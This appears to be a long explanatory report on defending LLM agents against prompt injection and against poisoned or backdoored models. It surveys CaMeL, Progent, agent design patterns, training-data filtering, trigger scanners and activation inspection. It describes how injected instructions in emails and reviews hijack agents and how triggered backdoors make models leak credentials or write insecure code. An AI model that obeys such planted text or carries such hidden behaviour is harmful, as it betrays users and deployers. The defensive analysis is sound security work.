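*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results. Using OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

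Later descriptions of CaMeL's usefulness conflict. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of their five models. The choice of model may explain some of the disagreement. CaMeL's privileged model has to write a correct program before it sees any of the data, which is probably harder for a small model such as GPT-4o-mini than for o3.

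Some requests don't suit a fixed plan, however capable the model is. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the steps depend on the email's contents and can't be planned before it is read. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence.

CaMeL also doesn't prevent false answers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that in a two-model agent with a fixed plan, an injection can't add a tool call but can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. In David C's recruiting example, a candidate's hidden instruction could still raise their score, because the score is the answer the recruiter asked for.

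Private information can leak without anyone copying it. For example, a plan might email a supplier only if the quarantined model answers yes to a question, and an injection might make that answer depend on a private note. The supplier can then learn something about the note from whether the email arrives, even if the email is harmless. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tagging only the data doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because the tags don't record what determined which steps ran. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two leaks that used indirect signals.

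The system also relies on correct labels. It treats the user's request as trusted, so if the user pastes in text from a malicious website, the privileged model may read the attacker's instruction as part of the request. Somebody has to write the rules for each tool and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says that asking ordinary users to think about such rules makes him "deeply nervous".

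### Six designs for narrower agents

Many organisations don't need an assistant that can take on any task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, some much simpler than CaMeL.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Choose an action from the list, if the attacker is the user |
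| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the contents of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about one document wrong |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text | Corrupt the data that the plan uses |
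| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside text, as in CaMeL | Change the text that the program handles, unless a rule prevents it |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into an action, such as a database search | Influence the choice of action, but not the wording of the reply |

The researchers recommend the action selector and context minimisation for a customer service chatbot. At the furniture shop, a customer might ask where their sofa is. The model would select the order lookup, and ordinary software would show the customer the delivery date. The model wouldn't read the order record, so an instruction hidden in a delivery note couldn't affect it.

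An agent built this way can't tell a customer whether other buyers find the sofa comfortable. The shop could use map-reduce for that: a model with no tools would read each review separately and return a comfort score from one to five, and software would calculate the average. A malicious review could produce a false score, but its writer could do the same by lying about the sofa. The customer would get a number instead of a helpful summary.

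One product can combine several designs. The shop could use the action selector for orders and map-reduce for reviews, and keep the general-purpose agent for staff who need help with documents the company wrote itself.

### Programmable permissions

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild their agent around an interpreter, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a checkpoint between an existing agent and its tools. The checkpoint compares every tool call with a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule can cover both the tool and the details of the call, such as allowing refunds only up to $50 and only for the order under discussion.

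The right permissions often depend on what the agent finds as it works. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice:

1. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. A language model proposes new rules that let the agent read messages, look up the account and post to Slack. Because these rules would widen the agent's permissions, they need approval.
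3. The agent finds the name of the Slack account. The language model proposes a rule that allows posts only to that account. This narrows the permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

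The injection might also mislead the model that proposes the rules, so Progent uses a solver, an ordinary program that works out logically whether a change would allow any new calls. Somebody has to approve any change that would, such as a rule that lets the agent send email. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%, without making the agents less useful on either. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and added an adaptive attack written by hand, averaging the results over three runs.

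| | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success in banking tasks | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success in Slack tasks | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success in office tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average share of user tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the fixed one, so it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that wording meant to look harmless to the model proposing the rules also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because the agent ignored every attack in them even without Progent. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools based on the same approach, though they are frank about these limits.

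Ma and colleagues' automated attacker is a harder test. It succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 28.0% against PIGuard, a detector. Progent seems much harder to defeat than a detector, but it doesn't stop every attack.

The studies disagree about how much this defence hampers the agent. Ma and colleagues found that it reduced performance on ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, the agent completed 18 percentage points fewer tasks under attack and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues also used the small Qwen model to write the rules, whereas Shi and colleagues had used the more capable GPT-4o. Poorly written rules could have blocked useful work. A shop that writes one fixed set of rules by hand would avoid most of the extra calls, but its agent would be less flexible.

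*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies two further limits. Progent checks tool calls but not the text an agent produces, so an injection could still put a false claim in the summary on Slack. Its protection also depends on correct and complete rules, and people make mistakes when writing them. Progent also doesn't track where the details of a call came from. If a rule allows email to any address, Progent can't distinguish an address supplied by the user from one supplied by an attacker.

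### Human approval

When their rules don't settle a case, CaMeL and Progent can both leave the decision to a person. This works only if the person notices bad requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that frequent requests take away much of the benefit of automation.

Experts can be fooled too. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while tired from jet lag. An attacker may also write a message that makes a dangerous action look reasonable to the person approving it.

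Approval is therefore more useful when requests are rare. Progent requests approval only when an agent's permissions would widen, and CaMeL can request it only for unfamiliar recipients. The furniture shop could let software approve small refunds for returned goods and send unusual ones to staff for approval. The request should show the amount and the receiving account, taken from the shop's own records, because an injection could also influence any explanation the agent writes.

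### Matching privileges to the author of the text

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A company wouldn't let an outsider use its internal tools, so it shouldn't give those tools to a model that is reading an outsider's email.

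Narisetty and colleagues compare defences of this kind to a security model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977. In one version of that model, a program that reads untrustworthy data drops to the data's level of trust and can no longer authorise actions that require a higher level.

At the furniture shop, an agent answering a customer could look up only that customer's orders, because the customer can already see them on the website. Customers can't issue their own refunds, so the agent couldn't either. It could submit a refund request, and the payment software would release the money once the warehouse had recorded the return. This also deals with the confused deputy problem, because the agent would have no authority beyond the customer's own.

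The rule becomes more restrictive when an agent reads text from several people. If a stranger's review enters the context while the agent is helping a customer, the agent's privileges should drop to the stranger's, so it would lose access to the customer's order. The shop would need a separate model to read reviews, much as in the dual LLM design.

Applying the rule also requires knowing who wrote each piece of text. For example, an order record comes from the shop's own database, but a customer typed the delivery note inside it. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specified how to label text by author, and they expect many real deployments to fail at this step.

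### Logging and uses to avoid

Because some attacks will get through, David C advises organisations to keep enough records to detect them. These may include everything the model receives and produces, and its use of tools and other software. The people reviewing the records need to know what normal activity looks like and what an attacker would probably want.

Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so failed tool calls can give early warning. If the shop's payment software rejects five of the agent's refund requests in an hour for being above the limit, staff should look at the text the agent was reading.

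David C also tells buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce the risk. His test of whether an organisation can tolerate the remaining risk rules out some uses. The furniture shop can accept an occasional wrong answer about a sofa, but it probably can't accept the risk of an agent that reads invoices from strangers and can change its suppliers' bank details. Staff should make those changes themselves, after checking with the supplier by phone.

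## Defences against poisoned data and tampered models

Limits on an agent's actions work against backdoors as well as malicious instructions in emails, but defenders can also stop poisoning earlier. A developer can keep poisoned data out of the training set, a deployer can check a model's files before opening them, and anyone with the weights can search them for a backdoor.

| Defence | What it can catch | What it assumes about the attacker | Who can apply it |
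|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Data from a source that turns out to be bad | They can't get text into a trusted source | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model |
| Fixed, hashed snapshots | Files that somebody swaps later | They act after the snapshot | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model |
| Deduplication and filtering | Repeated, strange or openly harmful text | Their poison looks different from ordinary text | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model |
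| Signatures | Altered copies of a known model | They don't control the publisher or its signing key | Users of open-weight models |
| Safe formats and malware scans | Harmful code in model files | They rely on code, not weights | Users of open-weight models |
| Trigger searches | Backdoors with a short, fixed trigger | They left traces of the trigger in the weights | Anyone with the weights |
| Inspection of activations | Unusual processing inside the model | They can't make the backdoor look like normal processing | Anyone with the weights |
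| Further clean training | Behaviour that the new examples contradict | They didn't prepare for that training | Anyone with the weights, and some customers through hosted fine-tuning |
| Limits and checks on actions | Harmful commands, payments and messages | They need the agent to act | Every deployer |

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also sorts defences by stage and describes those used during or after training as needing access to the model's internals. A furniture shop that rents its model doesn't have that access. The shop can limit the agent's actions and check any examples the shop uploads for fine-tuning, but it has to trust the model's maker to handle the other defences.

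### Records and snapshots of training data

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from, who supplied it and when. They help a developer avoid untrustworthy sources and find everything that came from a bad one, but they don't detect poison. If the shop learns that a contractor poisoned some example answers, it can delete all of that contractor's work and fine-tune again from an earlier copy of the model.

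A model's maker can't vet the writers of billions of web pages. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. But a stranger's comment can appear below an article on a trusted site, and Graf and colleagues observe that developers' filters mostly judge each page as a whole. They propose removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page over time to find new text from users.

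Website owners could help by requiring accounts or limiting how quickly people can post. Graf and colleagues found WordPress, a popular program for running websites, on 85.2% of the pages with comments that they identified, so changing its default settings could protect many sites at once.

Developers can also train on a fixed snapshot of the data and record a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. Anyone who downloads the dataset later can reject files that don't match. This would have stopped the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. Hashes don't help if the data was poisoned before they were recorded, as with a malicious Wikipedia edit made just before a snapshot. But a developer who keeps the snapshot can search it again when somebody discovers a new kind of poison.

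### What filters can remove

Deduplication removes repeated documents, so it can stop an attacker who posts the same page thousands of times. It made no difference to Graf and colleagues' planted comments, probably because each comment was on a different page.

The other filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments that had survived text extraction, but they also removed 92.8% of similar pages with their original comments. They were rejecting pages for their format, language or quality, and the poison had little effect on whether a page was removed.

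The share of poison that a filter must remove depends on how much the attacker has placed. As an illustration, suppose that 2,500 poisoned documents are in the data and 250 are enough for a backdoor. The filter has to leave fewer than 250, so it must remove more than

(2,500 − 250) ÷ 2,500 = 90%

of them. If the attacker had placed 25,000 documents, the filter would have to remove more than 99%. With only 300, removing 17% would be enough.

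Filters also remove clean documents by mistake. In a second illustration, a filter wrongly flags 1% of 100 million clean documents:

0.01 × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000

Even if this filter caught all 2,500 poisoned documents, they would make up only about 0.25% of the million or so documents it flagged, and people could not realistically check that many by hand.

A model developer might accept a poison filter that wrongly removes 1% of clean text, since ordinary quality filters discard far more. The loss would matter more if the mistakes were concentrated in one subject. When Google searched the web for injected instructions, most matches were educational, and a poison filter could similarly remove articles that teach a model about computer security.

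### Filtering examples for fine-tuning

Filters can work very well when poisoned data looks strange. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on a standard backdoor dataset. One looked for unusual word frequencies, and the other used a language model to judge the examples. Both caught every poisoned example, but they also wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset. At those rates, a shop with 5,000 clean support conversations would lose 180 or 390 of them.

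The same filters caught less than 6% of a subtler kind of poison, in which each example looked harmless but the examples together made a model favour a particular country, religion or public figure. The filters flagged clean data about as often. Giving the judge a full description of the attack barely helped. Having another model reword every answer reduced the effect in many cases but did not reliably remove it.

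The main tests used only poisoned training examples. Draganov and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, whereas the number of poisoned examples mattered most for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A shop that got its training data from several independent suppliers might therefore dilute this kind of poison. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with audits of the finished model.

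Audits can also miss hidden behaviour. When the researchers questioned models directly and used another model to judge the answers, the judge flagged a problem in every test of a model with the ordinary version of the attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The method worked much less well when the bias appeared only with a trigger.

### Checking a model's files

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary security practices and malware scanning as the first defence against harmful code in a model's files.

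A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since. It would expose an altered copy of a known model, provided the user checks that the key belongs to the real publisher. The check is needed because an attacker can sign too: PoisonGPT's creators could have produced a valid signature with their own key. A signature can't reveal poisoning that happened before the publisher signed the model.

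The shop can record the hash of a model's files when it approves them and compare it with the hashes of later downloads. This would have exposed the changed chat templates in the Mir2k campaign. But those files contained hidden malware before the change, so the shop would also have needed to inspect the first version.

Safe file formats prevent some attacks without detecting them. For example, a Safetensors file stores weights and a description of their layout, but it can't hold commands that run when software loads it, as a pickle file can. A safe format doesn't protect users who run extra code from the publisher, and it doesn't stop someone from putting false instructions in a separate chat template.

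Scanners can check older formats and accompanying code, but they miss some attacks, as Ali and Case's did. The shop should therefore open an unfamiliar model on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or customer data.

### Why a good test score doesn't show that a model is clean

Suppose the shop's new model does well on standard tests. This is evidence that the model is clean only if a backdoored model would probably have done worse. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief,

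odds of a backdoor after a pass = odds before × (chance that a backdoored model passes ÷ chance that a clean model passes)

If a test doesn't contain the trigger, a poisoned model is almost as likely to pass as a clean one, so the result hardly changes the odds that the model is poisoned. Hu and colleagues' poisoned and clean models had nearly identical benchmark scores. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On average, they scored within about 2.5% of matching clean models.

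Scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, showed larger differences, of up to 10%. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the score, while those that changed a model's tone or the opinion it expressed of a person raised it. To notice this, a deployer would need to compare the model with a clean one that had otherwise received the same training, and deployers rarely have one.

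Testing with harmful requests may reveal more, since two of Hughes and colleagues' models with refusal backdoors answered 23% and 45% of such requests even without the trigger. The shop would have good reason to reject a model that did this, whatever caused it.

### How Microsoft searches for a trigger

Trying every possible trigger is impossible. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible sequences of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data:

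1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to repeat training examples, especially poisoned ones.
2. Software finds strings that recur in the outputs.
3. The scanner adds pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner keeps the ten candidates that best fit this pattern.
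4. It checks whether any of the ten sharply changes the model's answers.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model give a fixed answer, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, scanning the 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face would produce more than 32,000 false alarms.

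The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the planted behaviour.

When the scanner failed on a fixed-answer backdoor, its score was close to zero, so a user would have had no warning. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

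Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is true of the search, but the final check used different scores for fixed answers and insecure code. A defender looking for another kind of behaviour would need to design a suitable score. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner can't examine models available only through an API, and Microsoft advises using it as one of several defences.

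### When the trigger is harder to find

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. On each model, they tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings. The researchers therefore showed that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not that a defender would think to try it.

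Automated searches that adjusted a prompt step by step never found the planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, which also work on clean models.

Triggers that depend on a situation are harder still to identify. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the planted behaviour and tried to work out its trigger from the model's internal processing. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

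*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that trigger searches can't work against poisoning that uses no trigger. Defenders can instead look for the harmful behaviour directly, for example by checking the code a model writes for security flaws. Customers of a commercial model can do this too, since they can see its output.

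### Inspecting activations

A backdoor can also show up in a model's activations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple classifiers trained on activations detected when test models were about to misbehave. The classifiers gave a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time.

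These classifiers can detect a backdoor only when something triggers it, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking a new download. Detecting a backdoor also doesn't show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that detected triggers almost perfectly in models with backdoors that made them switch languages, but those features did not necessarily control the switch.

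Haselhorst and colleagues try to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They train a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour, so the two should differ most on prompts that resemble the trigger.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models on 518 groups of prompts and ranked the groups by how much the activations differed. They scored each list of the top ten groups from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The lists scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with about 0.02 for a random order.

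This can give a defender useful clues, but a person has to decide whether the results look suspicious, because some group will always rank first, even for a clean model. The researchers included a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain similar prompts. A defender with a less suitable collection might see nothing unusual. The method also needs a clean reference model.

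Other scanners do not reliably identify clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an initial test on three backdoored and five clean models, in which the scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" instead of "clean". An organisation that rejected every model labelled "suspicious" would therefore reject some clean ones.

### Training a backdoor away

A defender can train a suspect model further on clean examples, whether or not a scan has found anything. This worked against Sanderson and colleagues' refusal backdoors, and it removed most of the general bias that Graf and colleagues planted in their larger models. It did not work against the command that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining.

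Training works best when the new examples contradict the planted behaviour. The shop can reasonably guess that an attacker might want to switch off refusals, and train the model on examples of refusing harmful requests, but it can't prepare examples against every possible command. If the behaviour stops appearing in tests, the shop still won't know whether training removed it or the tests just didn't include the trigger.

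More specialised training may help. One method disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method helped remove backdoors from test models without defenders needing to know the trigger, but concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning can't be relied on to clean a model.

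Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of the network instead. Removing half the attention heads, which pass information between tokens, cut the average success of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that made answers more negative were harder to remove. When the researchers deleted 90% of the parts they targeted, these backdoors still succeeded 61–81% of the time, even though the models' knowledge scores were no better than guessing.

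The most reliable remedy is to remove the poisoned data and retrain the model from scratch. Normally only the original developer can do this, and it would be extremely expensive for a leading model.

### Stopping the harmful action

An agent with a backdoor can do little damage if it can't carry out the planted action. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in a sandbox, giving them only the permissions they need, and requiring approval for risky operations. A deployer can also have a classifier check commands before they run. These defences don't depend on finding the trigger, and they work with rented and open-weight models.

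*SilentCall* applies this approach to a backdoor that makes an agent send out login details through an extra tool call. Its defences inspect the tool calls, so they don't need the model's weights or training data. At the furniture shop, similar software could block any call that sends information to an unfamiliar server.

Action checks are much weaker when the harm is in the agent's normal work. A backdoored shopping assistant can quietly favour one brand without using a forbidden tool. Hu and colleagues are particularly concerned that coding agents might add subtle security flaws suited to each project, though they did not test whether poisoned pretraining data could cause this. Permission software would let the agent write the code, so somebody would have to review it.

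### Whether defenders have the advantage

In 2025 Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". An attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the finished model, so the defender can use newer methods. The poison may also have to survive later training and defences designed to remove it. Prompt injection gives attackers more freedom, because they can study a defence and then revise their text.

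Hu and colleagues are less optimistic about inspecting the data. They argue that filters would need to catch almost all the poison, because a small amount can be enough and can look like ordinary prose. They consider limits on actions more practical. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both this study and the one behind Anthropic's post.

A filter needs to catch nearly all the poisoned data only if the attacker has planted far more than the attack requires. A weaker filter might still help against a complicated backdoor, because Hu and colleagues' rare trigger worked much less often on their largest agent when they used less poison.

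Anthropic's argument also has limits. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run publicly released filters on their own text before posting it, so moving second gives a defender little advantage if the attacker has already tested the filter. Hu and colleagues' replaceable program shows that the attacker also may not have to commit to everything in advance.

Defenders can use new detection methods to look for poison planted earlier. The original developer benefits most, because it can inspect both the stored training data and the weights. An organisation running an open-weight model can rescan the weights but usually can't see the pretraining data. One that rents its model can inspect neither, so it relies on the developer to look for poison and on the limits it sets on the model to contain any the developer misses.

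## Whether injection and poisoning matter more to an organisation than jailbreaks

An organisation that builds on another company's model has little influence over how that company trained it. It does decide which documents, tools and files the model gets. This is one reason to think that a deployer should worry more about prompt injection and poisoning than about jailbreaks. The full argument has five premises:

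1. Injection and poisoning harm the deployer and its users, while a jailbreak gives a willing user something they asked for.
2. Adapting a model adds ways in, through retrieval, tools, fine-tuning data and downloaded files.
3. One planted text or backdoor can reach many users and keep working for a long time.
4. Ordinary testing may not reveal the attack.
5. The model's maker can't fix the deployer's design.

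### Who pays for a jailbreak

If an injected email makes the furniture shop's agent leak a customer's address, the customer loses privacy and the shop may lose their business. Jailbreaking the same agent to get weapon instructions doesn't make other customers' orders any less safe.

A chatbot's answers can still harm the company that runs it. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off part of its chatbot after a customer got it to swear and criticise the company. The next month a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. Nobody had attacked that chatbot, but the case shows that a company can be liable for what its chatbot says. A customer who tricked a chatbot on purpose would have a much weaker claim than that passenger, though a person whom the customer went on to hurt might have a stronger claim than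 the customer.

An organisation can also be harmed by the misuse of a model it has never used. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), citing public reports, describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. The attacker used a Chinese-made AI tool for finding security weaknesses, which ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks could not have stopped a stranger from running an open-weight model, so they could only have made their own systems harder to break into, as they would against any other attacker.

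Misuse of the most capable models may do society more harm than injection and poisoning together, especially if it helps someone make a biological weapon. Governments and model makers therefore have good reason to put jailbreaks first. The furniture shop can do much less about that danger, because an attacker it turns away can try another model.

### More ways in

If a chatbot receives only its owner's instructions and a visitor's message, outsiders must use that message to attack it while it is running. Each document source or connected tool lets more people put text in front of the model. Fine-tuning lets the people who supply the examples influence the model, and downloading a model lets whoever prepared the files do the same.

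The number of ways into an agent is a poor measure of the damage an attack can do, though. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes an assessment that scored 100 agents on how easily attackers could reach them, how much harm a hijacked agent could do and how good its defences were. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the riskiest. The headline, that only 11% of agents "survive" a hostile document, is misleading because the 11% were agents with both many ways in and strong defences. A well-protected agent with few ways in would not have counted.

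As Tech Times points out, a hijacked agent does little damage if it can only read a calendar, and much more if it can write to customers or make payments. This is the best objection to counting entry points, but read-only access isn't always harmless. If the calendar is private and the agent's answers can include links or images from the web, an injected instruction might still leak an appointment. An attack on a chatbot with no private data and no tools can do much less harm.

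### How far an attack spreads

Airbnb told US congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Nobody has reported a backdoor in it. But if a model used at that scale had a backdoor whose trigger appeared in one exchange in 10,000, the backdoor could activate about eight times a day.

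Replacing a model can also take a long time. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, although it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. How long a backdoor lasts therefore depends partly on how the deployer has built its software.

Jailbreaks can spread too, because people post them online. Each new user still has to decide to try one, whereas a planted page can affect people who only asked an ordinary question. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 complicates the argument, since one jailbreak led to every customer losing the model for more than two weeks. And many planted texts reach almost nobody. An instruction in an obscure product review does nothing until an agent reads it, and the shop can delete it in a minute. A backdoor also does no harm if its trigger never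 comes up.

### What ordinary testing misses

The premise about testing is much stronger for backdoors than for prompt injection. The shop can email its own agent a harmless test instruction and see whether the agent follows it. This can reveal the weakness, though it won't predict how well the agent would resist a determined attacker. To find a backdoor by testing, the shop would need to know or guess the trigger.

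Particular words can also change a model's behaviour without anyone having planned it. CrowdStrike (2025), a security company, gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The researchers added irrelevant details to the system prompt, such as who the code was for and where the customer was based. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, which produced 250 answers per version. A second model graded the security of the code. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

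With no added details, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, a subject the Chinese government considers sensitive, the figure was 27.2%. This is a relative increase of

(27.2 − 19) ÷ 19 ≈ 43%

A company that tried 20 tasks with the reference to Tibet and 20 without it would expect about five vulnerable programs in the first set and four in the second, and would probably not notice the difference. With 121 versions, a few large differences could arise by chance, but CrowdStrike reported statistically significant effects for several of the added details and found similar or stronger biases in a smaller model trained on R1's answers.

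The researchers found the pattern because they could guess which subjects to try, but they could not have guessed a random string. They advise testing a model in the setting where it will be used, since general benchmarks are not enough. Such testing would help a charity that works with Tibetans, because its ordinary prompts contain the relevant words, but it would not help a company whose tests never mention them.

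Ordinary tests can miss jailbreaks too. AISI's experts needed more than seven hours to jailbreak one model, and few deployers would spend that long testing. The difficulty of testing is therefore a reason to fear backdoors in particular, but only a weak reason to rank injection above jailbreaking.

### What the maker can and can't repair

The maker of a rented model doesn't know whether the shop has connected it to a payment system or which strangers can add to the shop's documents. David C writes that organisations have to manage the risk of injection in how they design, build and run the system. He also recommends training developers, because even experienced web programmers often don't understand the attack.

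This applies best to software that a deployer has built itself. A company that buys a finished assistant may have no more control over its design than over the model. Microsoft's customers, for example, couldn't have fixed EchoLeak, which Microsoft repaired without their help. Model makers also help by training models to resist injection, and only the maker can remove a backdoor from a model it rents out.

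The premise is therefore about who should act, not which attack does the most damage. It may make sense for the shop to spend more on a moderate risk it can reduce than on a larger one it can't. The shop is also partly responsible for preventing jailbreaks, because it writes its own system prompt.

### Rare attacks and ordinary flaws

None of the five premises mentions how often the attacks happen. A rough way to include this is

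expected yearly loss = successful attacks per year × average cost of each

Suppose the shop expects ten embarrassing jailbreaks a year, at a cost of $500 each. A backdoor that would cost it $500,000 matters equally if the chance of suffering one in a year is 1%:

10 × $500 = 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000

If the chance is lower than 1%, the jailbreaks matter more. The amounts are invented, and nobody knows the true chance. None of the confirmed attacks through Hugging Face relied on altered weights, though the scans that found them would have missed most backdoors hidden in weights. The argument for ranking this form of poisoning above jailbreaks is based on laboratory experiments and on how much harm a backdoor could do, and there are almost no recorded losses to support it.

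The evidence for prompt injection is better. Researchers have repeatedly used it to take private data from real products, and criminals have tried to make money from it, though known losses are still few.

An organisation may well lose more to ordinary software flaws, such as SQL injection, than to any of the three attacks. This doesn't show which of the three matters most, but the shop should repair its payment software before it buys an injection detector. Some defences limit the harm from both software flaws and attacks on the model. For example, an agent with narrow permissions can do less damage whether a stranger's email or a programming mistake sets it off.

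### The House chairmen's report on Chinese models

Some members of the US Congress are concerned about hidden behaviour in downloaded models. On November 20, 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation covered the models' origin, data and training, and how companies acquire them.

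The chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. The extent of their use is hard to track because a company can download a model without paying the developer or signing anything.

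A company can also build another company's model into its own product under a new name. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the base model. If the base model had contained a backdoor that survived Anysphere's training, Cursor's customers would have inherited it from a company they didn't know they were relying on.

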